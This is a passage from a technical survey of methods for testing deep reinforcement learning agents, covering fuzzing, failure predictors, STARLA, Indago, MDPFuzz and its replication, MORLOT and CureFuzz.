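A performance test replays the first 20 button presses of a random fuzz trace, then lets the agent play to the end. The tester compares the agent's total reward with the reward from continuing the trace instead, then repeats the test with the first 40 presses, the first 60 and so on.

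After 20,000 episodes of training, none of the agents came close to the fuzz traces. After 80,000, only the 2-moves agent beat them from positions early in the level. The traces are fixed lists of button presses that ignore what is on the screen, so the agents did poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because fuzzing selected the lists for scoring well on this exact level, and they would be useless on a slightly different one.

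### A game that can be rewound

The search has to return to earlier states repeatedly, so it needs a simulator that can load a saved state or restart and replay its moves exactly. The tests replay button presses from the start of the level. If the game is random, the same presses may lead to different states, so the ten repeats of a test may have different starting points. Betten and colleagues avoid this by storing the simulator's state and random key in the test case, but not every simulator gives access to both, and a physical robot has no saved state to load.

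A search must also be able to solve the task. In Super Mario Bros., a mistake is usually fatal within a few steps, so the search doesn't have to go back far. If a mistake took 40 steps to prove fatal, with two actions available at each step, the search might have to try 2^40 sequences, about a trillion, before it got back to the mistake. Treating similar states as the same, for example by ignoring the game clock, reduces the work. Fuzzing could use a recording of a human player instead of the reference trace, but a recording of a successful run contains no backtracking and so gives no boundary states.

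In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) report that the search took 8 to 153 seconds on the game's first four levels. They used the boundary tests to repair agents, retraining them on the parts of successful fuzz traces close to each failure. On level 3, which had 31 test cases, the first round of repair brought the failure rate close to zero. The agents still scored badly because they now died at a point that none of the tests covered. A second round, with extra examples from that point, raised their scores and kept the failure rate low. On level 4, the first round mostly fixed the tests that had failed but caused failures elsewhere, and the second round fixed most of those. Simply training for another 15,000 episodes did not make the agents safer on either level.

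The team retested the repaired agents at the same boundary states that had guided the repair, so the low failure rates are weak evidence about the rest of the level. In *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci look for weaknesses by extracting rules from a policy's decisions rather than by singling out individual states. They generalise the rules using knowledge of the task and make the policy follow the general versions. If performance improves, the policy had failed to learn the general rule.

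### Ranking decisions by their effect on safety

A depth-first search finds boundary states only along one path. The method in *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) considers all states at once, but it needs a complete model of the environment, a deterministic policy, and a safety requirement with a threshold δ, such as avoiding collisions with probability at least 0.95. Like Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu, it uses only the policy's action in each state, not the network's internals.

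For every state s, a model checker calculates two probabilities of staying safe. The optimistic estimate e_opt(s) assumes the best possible action in every state where the policy's choice is still unknown, and the pessimistic estimate e_pes(s) assumes the worst. The importance of a state is the largest difference that one action there can make to the optimistic estimate:

rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [ e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′) ]

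The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark s as safe if e_pes(s) ≥ δ and as unsafe if e_opt(s) < δ.
3. Stop if the two estimates nearly agree in every state, or if the test budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, ask the policy for its action in the m highest-ranked states.
5. Delete the actions it did not choose there from the model, and return to step 1.

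On the small grid with δ = 1, g3 and g4 have rank 1 at the start and all other states have rank 0, so the ranking finds both boundary states, whichever move comes first. Suppose the policy runs in g3 and jumps in g4. Once the other two actions are deleted, the pit can be reached only from a4, where every policy falls. Checking the policy's action in these two states is therefore enough to prove it safe from every state where safety is possible.

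Suppose instead that it jumps in both. Then g3 is unsafe, and the choices in g1 and g2 now matter because one of the two moves in each leads to g3. Both states get rank 1 in the next round, and the algorithm checks what the policy does in them. In this way, the unsafe region grows backwards from the hazard until it contains every state from which the policy fails.

The guarantee holds because the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst action wherever the policy's choice is unknown, so the real policy cannot do worse. Each newly revealed decision can only raise e_pes and lower e_opt, and the two are equal once every decision is revealed. If the budget runs out earlier, the bounds reached so far are still valid.

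### Results on a grid, a drone and a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues first tested an agent on a grid with lava and slippery tiles, which has 196 states, counting each direction the agent can face separately. After querying the agent for 33 decisions, the algorithm had classified 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. The unsafe count includes any states where no policy could be safe. A version that picked states at random but was otherwise the same needed decisions for nearly every state. The first agent had always started from the same place in training. A second agent, trained from random starts, proved safe in every state where a policy could be safe.

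The drone example had 25,517 states and five policies for different levels of wind. Earlier work on safe control had computed these policies from a formal model, but the algorithm still found faults in two of them. The policy for the second-highest wind level was unsafe in 15 states where a safe choice existed, and the policy for the highest level was unsafe in 775 such states. At the lowest level, verification took 269 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 without it.

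Random testing with 50,000 queries found 613 failed tests for the policy with 15 faulty states. Some of those tests may have started where no policy could be safe, and others may have failed by chance because of the wind. Random testing can't distinguish these cases from real faults, but testers can do so with the model, because the first optimistic estimate shows what the best policy could achieve from each state. Steinmetz and colleagues' definition of a bug requires this check.

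Testing every important state was too slow for the Atari game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states. Pranger and colleagues instead grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. If any tested state failed, they labelled the whole group unsafe; otherwise they labelled it safe. With groups of 25 states on average, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five. But it no longer proves that every state in a "safe" group is safe, since an untested one may still lead to a collision.

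### The model it requires

The method needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition between them. In Skiing, a state consists of the skier's position, tilt and speed. A comparable model of Super Mario Bros. would have to track Mario and every enemy together. The depth-first search only needs to be able to play the game.

A developer with such a model could also compute the safest policy directly, since the optimistic estimate describes what that policy would achieve. Importance-driven testing therefore makes most sense when the learned policy has other advantages, such as speed, or when the model covers only the part of the environment that matters for safety. A drone proved safe in modelled wind may still crash in gusts stronger than those in the model. Pranger and colleagues plan to learn models from data for environments with continuous states and actions. The guarantee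 would then also depend on the learned model's accuracy.

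## Predicting where an agent will fail from its training record

Few developers have a complete model of the environment, but anyone who trains an agent can log its training. An agent plays thousands of episodes during training and fails in many of them. If the finished agent is still weak in the situations where its earlier versions failed, developers can use the log to choose where to test it.

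In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this on two tasks. In the first, the agent drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. In the second, it has to keep a simulated human body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. A test case is a track shape in the first task and a starting pose in the second. After a little under 300,000 episodes of training, the median standing agent fell only once in 110,000 random episodes.

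### A predictor trained on weaker agents

Failures as rare as this give a learning program almost nothing to work with. To learn what makes a pose difficult from the finished agent alone, the team would have needed far more episodes than the training itself took. They used the training log instead. Each entry records the starting condition x, the stage of training and the amount of random exploration at the time (together called θ), and whether the agent failed. From these entries, a neural network learns to estimate

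f(x, θ) = probability of failure from x for an agent described by θ

The team left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often.

To search for a failure, the method draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and calculates f for each. It then runs the agent only on the track or pose with the highest value. If the agent passes, the method draws a new batch. Calculating f takes very little computation compared with a run in the simulator.

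A small example shows how much depends on the ranking. Suppose a predictor has scored five tracks and the tester can afford two runs.

| Track | Score | What the finished agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | crash |
| B | 0.6 | finish |
| C | 0.5 | crash |
| D | 0.2 | finish |
| E | 0.1 | finish |

The tester doesn't know the values in the last column. Running the two tracks with the highest scores, A and B, reveals one crash. Two tracks picked at random would reveal 0.8 crashes on average, so the predictor has barely helped. Track B has a high score because the agent used to crash on tracks like it, but the agent has since learned to drive them. If the tester retrained the predictor without the oldest episodes and B's score fell to 0.4, the tester would run A and C instead and find both crashes. Halving all five scores would not change which tracks the tester runs, because that choice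 depends only on the order of the scores.

In the real experiments, the ranking saved a great deal of testing. The table shows the median, over five agents, of the expected number of episodes before the first failure.

| | Random testing | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the standing task, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. On the standing task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, which was better than random testing but far worse than the predictor. For one of the five agents, none of the old failures happened again.

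### Correcting the estimated failure rate

A tester who picks difficult tracks on purpose will see more crashes than the agent would have in ordinary use. To estimate the ordinary failure rate, Uesato and colleagues use importance weighting, which counts each failure for less the more the method favoured its starting condition:

1. Draw a starting condition x at random.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
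3. Run the agent from x. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total S.
4. After T runs, estimate the failure rate as Z × S / T, where Z is the average of √f(x) over a large number of random starting conditions. Calculating Z requires no runs.

Suppose 90 percent of tracks are easy and the agent crashes on 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent are hard, and it crashes on 16 percent of those. The true crash rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.025. If the predictor is accurate, the method keeps easy tracks with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.4, so Z is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13. On average, 1,300 runs will include 900 easy tracks with 9 crashes and 400 hard tracks with 64 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5.6 percent, more than twice the true rate. The weighted sum S is 9 × 10 + 64 × 2.5 = 250, so the estimate is 0.13 × 250 / 1,300 = 0.025.

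The estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is wrong, as long as f is never zero where a failure is possible. A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise. The square root gives the least variance when f is accurate and chance affects the outcome of a run.

If the predictor wrongly scores a kind of track as very safe, the method will hardly ever test it, and a limited number of runs will usually underestimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running ordinary random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

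The weighted method needed 750 driving runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. On the standing task, the weighted method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. These savings are much smaller than the savings in finding a first failure, because an accurate estimate requires samples of every common kind of failure, while a search needs only one example.

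### STARLA and recombined episodes

STARLA, the guided method that beat random testing on CartPole, scores whole episodes instead of starting conditions. Zolfagharian and colleagues designed it for agents trained by deep Q-learning. For each action available in a state, such an agent calculates a *Q-value*, its estimate of the total reward it can still collect if it takes that action.

CartPole's four numbers vary continuously, so two episodes almost never pass through exactly the same state. STARLA therefore uses *state abstraction*, which treats similar states as one. It puts two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group if, for every action a,

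⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets the size of the groups. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 41.3 for left and 42.8 for right belongs with a state whose values are 41.7 and 42.2, since both pairs round up to 42 and 43. The physical positions of the cart and pole play no direct part.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It takes an unordered list of the groups an episode visited and outputs the probability that the episode contains a failure. For CartPole, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested it on 2,111 episodes. Of these, 611 came from the agent's training, with later episodes more likely to be selected, and 1,500 were random runs of the finished agent. STARLA therefore depends less on old failures than the DeepMind method does.

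The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on the size of the groups. With 195,073 tiny groups, it was right for 63 percent of episodes, slightly worse than predicting a pass every time. With 1,035 groups it was right for 97 percent, and with four, 77 percent. The classifier's input covers the complete episode, including the last steps before the cart leaves the track, which makes a failure easier to recognise than it would be to predict from the start.

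A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and altering the best of them, then searches for new failing episodes:

1. Start with 1,500 random episodes of the finished agent.
2. Score each episode on its total reward, its predicted probability of failure, and how clearly the agent preferred its chosen actions to the second-best ones. Low rewards, high probabilities and narrow preferences count as promising.
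3. Cut a promising episode at a random step, find another episode that visits the same group of states as the one at the cut, and swap their endings.
4. Occasionally change one state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and run the agent from there.
5. Keep the best episodes on each score and repeat for up to ten generations. Save every episode that reaches a set threshold on any of the three scores.

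Step 3 requires no simulation. If two episodes pass through the same group, and one recovers while the other runs off the track, the algorithm joins the beginning of the first to the ending of the second. This produces a new candidate failure made entirely of recorded steps.

### Whether the agent could reach a spliced episode

The two states at a join have similar Q-values but may differ physically, so the joined episode may be impossible. Zolfagharian and colleagues check this by executing the saved episodes at the end of the search. They set the simulator to the episode's first state and let the agent act. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they show it the recorded state instead of the current one. If it still chooses differently, they discard the episode.

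They defend this substitution by arguing that real sensors are imprecise and that the two states were usually similar. In CartPole, 94 percent of the pairs had a cosine distance below 0.25. But cosine distance compares only the proportions between the state's four numbers, not their size. A cart near the centre and a cart ten times as far out have a distance of zero if their velocities and pole angles also differ by a factor of ten. A failing episode with no substitution is a real failure from its starting state. One that needed a substitution shows only that the agent can fail if it receives a wrong reading at that moment, and standard CartPole has no sensor error.

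About 43 percent of the CartPole episodes that STARLA executed were confirmed failures. The gap between 43 and 97 percent could be due to spliced episodes that were impossible, or to episodes that qualified through their low reward or narrow preferences rather than their predicted probability of failure.

The second test subject was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on its right. The team counted a failure whenever the car went over the left edge. Within 2,948 episodes, STARLA found 466 failures and random testing found 390. When the budget included the 1,500 random episodes at the start, the figures were 657 and 591, an 11 percent advantage for STARLA. Its advantage on CartPole, measured the same way, was 25 percent.

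These comparisons count episodes, not time. A STARLA search on CartPole took 89 minutes on average, and Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge that random testing might find more failures where simulation is fast. The team also used the search results to derive short rules that describe when the agent fails. According to one rule, failure is likely when the cart is near the right end of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. To keep the pole from falling, the agent has to push the cart further right and off the track.

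### Indago and the search over configurations

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, returned to predicting failure from the starting conditions. Their tool, Indago, works with *environment configurations*. In its parking task, a configuration specifies the target space, the car's position and heading, and which other spaces are occupied. In the other two tasks, it specifies 47 joint positions and velocities for a humanoid robot that has to walk, and the track for a small self-driving car.

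The classifier is a small neural network trained on pairs of a configuration and its outcome. Unlike the DeepMind predictor, it doesn't take the stage of the agent's training as an input, so Biagiola and Tonella removed the first 50 percent of the log for parking, 10 percent for walking and 30 percent for driving. Failures were scarce in the remaining data, so they gave each failure more weight when training the classifier.

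The classifier serves as a *surrogate model*, a stand-in that takes less computation than running the agent. One of the two search methods, hill climbing, starts from a configuration, makes small changes to it, keeps the version with the highest predicted probability of failure and repeats this until time runs out. To choose a change, it can calculate which number in the configuration most influences the prediction and whether to raise or lower it. The other method, a genetic algorithm, also swaps parts between configurations. Both can start from configurations that the agent failed in training. The simulator runs only the final result of each search.

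The tester can set a configuration directly, so Indago avoids STARLA's problem with impossible episodes. It also rejects any change that breaks the rules of the environment, such as putting a parked car in the target space. Biagiola and Tonella then trained the agents further on the failures the methods found, and each agent learned to handle all of them, so none of the failures came from an impossible configuration.

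Each method produced 100 configurations for the simulator, with 5 seconds to search for each one, or 30 for driving. Walking and driving are partly random, so the team ran each of those configurations ten times and counted it as a failure if more than half the runs failed. "Best of many" is the DeepMind search method, which scores random configurations and picks the one with the highest score. The hill climbing and genetic rows show the versions that start from training failures and use the most influential number. All figures are averages over ten repetitions.

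| Failing configurations | Parking | Walking | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The paper's headline figure, 50 percent more failures than the DeepMind method, is for hill climbing. The genetic algorithm found more failures, but Biagiola and Tonella prefer hill climbing because its failures were more varied. They grouped the failures by the path the agent took. The genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures fell almost entirely into a few groups, so many of them probably revealed the same weakness.

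The classifier that guided these searches was poor. On held-out parking data, only 24 percent of the configurations it classed as failures were real failures, and it caught only 17 percent of all failures. The search could still use it because the search needs only a rough direction, and the simulator checks the result. On the parking task, however, replaying old failures did better than both forms of search, so it is hard to tell how much the search contributed beyond its starting points.

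### When old failures mislead

Early failures are most useful if some situations are hard for every version of the agent. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal case as

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the agent. If the formula holds, all versions have the same ranking of difficult situations, and the predictor can learn it from weak agents that fail often. It can even get h wrong, since a constant factor doesn't affect the ranking and cancels out of the weighted estimate. The authors say that the formula won't hold exactly and that the method is insufficient if the finished agent fails in completely different ways.

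In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a real log departs from this ideal. They reran 4,547 parking configurations from a published training log with the finished agent. Only 91 outcomes, or 2 percent, changed, but the log contained few failures. Of slightly under 120 recorded failures, 71, or about 60 percent, were now passes. Another 20 configurations had changed from pass to failure. These made up nearly a third of the finished agent's failures, and a tester who replayed only the old failures would have missed them.

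An agent may not repeat a failure from training for several reasons. It may have since learned to handle the situation. The failure may have been caused by a random action that the agent took to explore during training. Sometimes the training conditions also differ from the test conditions. The DeepMind driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on could occur in the tests, and none of those caused another failure.

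New failures appear because agents don't improve steadily. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of an agent trained to stand, taken from different points in training, and found that the failure rate rose and fell, so the last version was not a safe choice. Random testing could not identify the best version because 36 of the 50 never failed within its limit of 500,000 episodes. The predictor helped select a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have selected.

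Biagiola and Tonella also tested Indago on new agents trained on easier versions of the three tasks. Replaying these agents' training failures produced an average of only one or two new failures. For these agents, they replaced the classifier with a model that predicts how close the agent came to failing, measured, for example, by how low the robot sank or how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Starting from random configurations, hill climbing with this model found 3 failures in parking, 12 in walking and 10 in driving, while random testing found one at most. Near misses are much more common than failures, so the model has more examples to learn from, but a developer has to know the task well enough to define a near miss. In parking, where the team measured closeness to failure by the length of the episode, the new model did no better than the classifier.

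### Later tools and comparisons

*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by making the search favour configurations that differ from one another as well as ones that are likely to fail. The DreamTest tool, by Xu and colleagues, replaces Indago's predictor with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will do next and how the environment will respond. They train it on every observation, action and reward in the log, none of which Indago uses. For a new configuration, DreamTest uses the model to generate several imaginary episodes and averages the predicted chance that they end in failure.

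DreamTest's designers compared it with earlier surrogates on parking, humanoid and driving tasks, giving each method the same number of simulator runs. They excluded exact replays of known failures, which earlier evaluations had counted. The best combination of DreamTest and a search method found 29 percent more new failures than the best earlier combination in parking, 22 percent more with the humanoid and 79 percent more in driving. The designers were evaluating their own tool, but their counting rule is stricter than Indago's.

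STARLA is harder to compare with the others. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) left it out of its experiments because STARLA works only on deep Q-learning agents and needs their internal values. Zolfagharian and colleagues say their method doesn't require access to the agent's internals, but the Q-values it uses to group states come from the agent's network.

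*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that STARLA and Indago both need test cases already labelled as passes or failures. A company that buys a trained agent may not receive its training log. It could label random runs of the finished agent instead, but if failures are as rare as they were for the DeepMind standing agents, it would need hundreds of thousands of runs to collect even a few. MDPFuzz does not need a labelled log because it guides its search with the rewards from its own test runs.

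## MDPFuzz and what happened when it was replicated

MDPFuzz runs an agent from many starting states, records the total reward of each run, and makes small changes to the states that look most promising. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) presented it as the first fuzzing tool for learned controllers in general, and other researchers soon built on it and used it as a baseline. In 2024, a second team tried to replicate the results and found that the tool's main idea did not help it find failures.

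### How MDPFuzz searches

MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, because changing the scene halfway through a run could produce a sequence of events that would never happen in reality. In the driving simulator CARLA, for example, it changes the initial positions and angles of 100 vehicles.

MDPFuzz counts only serious outcomes, such as collisions, as failures, because a strange decision is weak evidence of a dangerous policy. Pang and colleagues support this with an experiment on a driving agent. In 1,000 runs of 100 decisions each, they forced the steering fully left or right at randomly chosen moments. One forced decision per run never caused a collision, and even 50 caused one in only 11.5 percent of runs.

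The search works as follows:

1. Fill a pool with random starting states. Run the agent from each state s and from a slightly shifted copy, s + Δ, and calculate the state's sensitivity, E(s) = |r(s) − r(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖, where r is the total reward and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the shift.
2. Pick a state from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Add a little random noise to it and check that the result is a valid starting state.
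4. Run the agent from the new state. If it crashes, save the state as a failure.
5. If it doesn't crash, add the new state to the pool if the run earned less reward than the run from the original state, or if it passed through an unfamiliar sequence of states.
6. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose a shift of 0.1 lowers the reward from 100 to 60 for one state and from 100 to 98 for another. Their sensitivities are 400 and 20, so MDPFuzz picks the first state 20 times as often. The idea is that small changes to a sensitive state are more likely to produce new behaviour.

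### Measuring whether a run is new

The second condition in step 5 is the coverage guidance, the tool's main innovation. MDPFuzz keeps a statistical summary of all earlier runs, and checking a new run against it takes 0.25 seconds however many runs there have been. Pang and colleagues measured 54 seconds to compare a new run directly with 1,000 stored ones.

The summary consists of two Gaussian mixture models. Each adds together several bell-shaped curves to estimate how densely the earlier runs cover each region. One model describes single states and the other describes pairs of consecutive states. The coverage of a run with M states is

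d = p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × … × [p(s_M−2, s_M−1) / p(s_M−2)]

where p is the estimated density. Each ratio describes how common the next state is after the current one. Pairs are enough because a Markov process has no memory of earlier states. A low d means that the run is unfamiliar, and MDPFuzz keeps its starting state if d is below a threshold τ, which Pang and colleagues set to 0.01.

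For a run of three states, suppose the models give p(s₀) = 0.5, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.1, p(s₁) = 0.4 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.02. Then

d = 0.5 × (0.1 / 0.5) × (0.02 / 0.4) = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005

Since d is below 0.01, the run counts as new. If the step from s₁ to s₂ had been ten times as common, d would have been 0.05 and the run would have counted as familiar. After each new run, MDPFuzz updates the models so that similar runs score higher. In Pang and colleagues' own example, the update raises a run's value from 0.008 to 0.048.

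The formula works less well on long runs. Runs in the original experiments lasted 100 to 300 steps, and densities, unlike probabilities, can be greater than 1. Ninety-nine ratios of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and ninety-nine ratios of 1.1 to about 12,500. This probably explains why Mazouni and Gotlieb, who replicated the work, found most values close to either zero or infinity. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 hardly changed their results.

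### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five models for 12 hours each, after two hours filling the pool. In the cooperative navigation task, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, and in Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot must cross obstacles. The figures are averages over three repetitions.

| Model | Mutated states | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA driver, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 |
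| CARLA driver, trained to imitate an expert | 3,167 | 88 |
| ACAS Xu networks | 161,543 | 136 |
| Cooperative navigation | 531,200 | 81 |
| Bipedal Walker | 6,602 | 124 |

Pang and colleagues then removed the coverage condition, so that only a drop in reward could add a state to the pool. This version found far fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions performed similarly for four hours. After that, the version without coverage found almost no new crashes and soon ran out of states to try, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours. They called the comparison strong evidence for coverage guidance.

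The MDPFuzz paper didn't compare MDPFuzz with random testing. The closest it has to a random baseline is the two hours of random sampling, which produced one crash for the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning. At that rate, 12 hours would have produced about six, compared with MDPFuzz's 162. But one crash is too few for a reliable estimate, and the two hours also included time spent calculating sensitivities.

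The team also retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes, with the correct actions labelled by hand. MDPFuzz then found 29 crashes in another 12-hour run, down from 139.

### Differences between the paper and the program

Mazouni and Gotlieb first ran the published program and then wrote their own version from the paper's description. They found several differences between the two and emailed Pang and colleagues to ask about them.

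The program caps every ratio in the coverage formula at 1, which the paper doesn't mention. Mazouni and Gotlieb think this was a deliberate simplification to treat densities as probabilities. The cap can change whether a run counts as new. If p(s₀) is 0.5 and the two ratios are 4 and 0.01, the published formula gives 0.02 and the run counts as familiar, but the program gives 0.005 and counts it as new.

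The program also updates one model with only the first state of each run and the other with only a tenth of the pairs. Pang and colleagues replied that this was a good compromise between speed and accuracy, and that the models were not powerful enough to estimate long sequences. The program's settings for cooperative navigation also differed, with one bell-shaped curve per model instead of ten. Pang and colleagues confirmed that they had used ten in the experiments and said they had changed the program later for testing and debugging.

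Two bugs affected cooperative navigation. First, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so the stored state changed as the agents moved. The pool filled up with the final states of finished runs, and a run that starts from such a state usually ends very quickly. Second, when computing the sensitivity score, the program calculated the shifted state but then ran the agents from the original one. Fixing only the first bug would have made the two runs identical and every sensitivity zero.

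In the Bipedal Walker code, the lines that ensured each mutation changed the state were disabled, so about 20 percent of mutations left it unchanged. Fixing this did not affect the results.

The original paper's main comparison was also hard to reconstruct. A version without coverage existed only for Bipedal Walker, and it still calculated coverage but ignored the result. When Mazouni and Gotlieb asked about the missing versions, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the condition for keeping states. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original experiments used this shortcut. If so, the version without coverage spent much of its 12 hours calculating coverage unnecessarily, and ran fewer tests than it could have.

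### The replication's results

After the bugs were fixed, a proper version without coverage found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four original subjects. On those three, it ran as many tests in less than 6 hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. Coverage helped only on CARLA, where the team allowed 24 hours. MDPFuzz also did better on cooperative navigation if at least one of the bugs was still present. This matches the original result, so Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were there during the original experiments.

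Mazouni and Gotlieb gave their own version of the program a budget of 5,000 tests, including those used to fill the pool. They set the budget in tests rather than hours because results measured in hours depend on the computer. They added random testing and three new subjects: CartPole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid. They repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA, and compared the medians.

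| Subject | Numbers that define a starting state | Failures found without coverage, compared with MDPFuzz | Both fuzzers compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 4 | 175% more | better |
| CARLA | 406 | 33% more | better |
| Cooperative navigation | 12 | no large difference | better |
| Bipedal Walker | 15 | no large difference | better |
| CartPole | 4 | no large difference | better |
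| Taxi | 4 | no large difference | better |
| Lunar Lander | 2 | no large difference | equal |

Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the version without coverage "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz, which is too strong for failure counts that were similar on five of the seven subjects. The phrase is a fairer description of running time. Calculating coverage more than doubled the total running time on every subject except CARLA, so it is a disadvantage even when both versions find the same number of failures. The CARLA result is less certain, because coverage helped in the repaired program and hurt in the new one, with only three repetitions each time.

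Poor settings don't seem to explain the result. The team tried 20 combinations of the number of curves and the models' update speed, and none was consistently best.

The tie on Lunar Lander was unexpected. The agent failed from only about 0.5 percent of starting states, so 5,000 random tests should find about 25 failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb checked 4 million evenly spaced starting states and found that the failures were concentrated in certain areas. A search that improves on earlier tests should have concentrated on those areas, but neither fuzzer did.

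The replication study recommends the simpler fuzzer, but says more research is needed before drawing conclusions about coverage guidance in general. Later work has not always reported this accurately. For example, *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) cites the replication as verifying that the mixture models are effective but slow.

### A random baseline that missed collisions

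In another replication the same year, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues found a problem with the baseline. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), studied MORLOT, which tests self-driving cars using reinforcement learning. While a self-driving car follows a route in CARLA, MORLOT's agent controls the vehicle in front, a pedestrian and the weather. The agent earns rewards for bringing the car closer to violating one of six requirements, such as staying in its lane. Haq, Shin and Briand, who developed MORLOT, had reported in 2023 that it did better than random testing.

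The published program had a setting, at first undocumented, that determined how it detected violations. By default, random testing relied only on the simulator's reported distances between objects. In most collisions, this distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the program didn't count them. MORLOT also used the simulator's collision sensors. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing with and without the collision sensors, with four hours per run and 20 repetitions. The table gives the average number of violations.

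| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The results without sensors matched the original paper. With sensors, there was no statistically significant difference between random testing and MORLOT.

MORLOT's agent had learned very little. It stored what it learned in a table with one row for each state, but each state was 19 numbers, most of them continuous, so the agent almost never saw the same state twice. It also tended to violate the easy requirements first and then spend the rest of its time trying to make the car hit a fixed object, such as a traffic sign. It never succeeded, but it kept earning high rewards for getting close.

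Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the table with a neural network and gave the agent a single goal of causing a collision between the car and the vehicle in front. On the straight and right-turn routes, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. On the left-turn route it did worse, because it earned steady rewards for steering close to the car without causing a collision. Under random actions, the vehicle in front usually went straight into an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocked part of the lane, and the car ran into it.

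The collisions on all three routes had much the same cause. The car could not avoid a vehicle that had stopped partly in its lane. A tool could therefore find twice as many collisions without finding a second weakness.

### Searching for different failures

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many failures as possible. They use quality-diversity search, which robotics researchers developed to find many different ways of doing a task.

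The tester first chooses a few measurements that describe how the agent behaves during a run. For a driving agent, these might be its average speed and its distance from the middle of the lane. In MAP-Elites, the common version of the method, the possible values of these measurements form a grid. The search changes earlier starting states, runs the agent from the new ones and places each run in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour. If the cell is already occupied, only the run with the lower reward stays, so a hundred nearly identical crashes would leave one example. At the end, the tester collects the failures from all the cells.

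Mazouni and colleagues report finding more varied failures than MDPFuzz on three subjects, without running more tests. How varied the failures appear, however, depends on the measurements chosen. For example, a grid based on speed and lane position can't distinguish a car that hits a pedestrian from one that hits a wall if both match on those measures.

CureFuzz, the tool introduced in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, keeps MDPFuzz's pool but measures novelty differently. It uses two neural networks of the same design. The first, T, has random weights that never change. The second, P, learns to reproduce the first one's output for every state that the tests encounter. The novelty of a state is

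E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

and the novelty of a run is the average over its states. T's output has no meaning in itself. But P has had more practice on familiar kinds of states, so it makes larger errors on unfamiliar ones. When CureFuzz picks a state to change, it considers both this novelty and the estimated chance of a crash.

The CureFuzz team reports finding more failures, and more types of failure, than the previous leading method. After they retrained the agents on those failures, another run of CureFuzz found 73 percent fewer failures. The same method guided the repair and measured the improvement, as was also the case with MDPFuzz's repair of ACAS Xu and with the repaired Super Mario Bros. agents.

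### Starting with the hardest tasks

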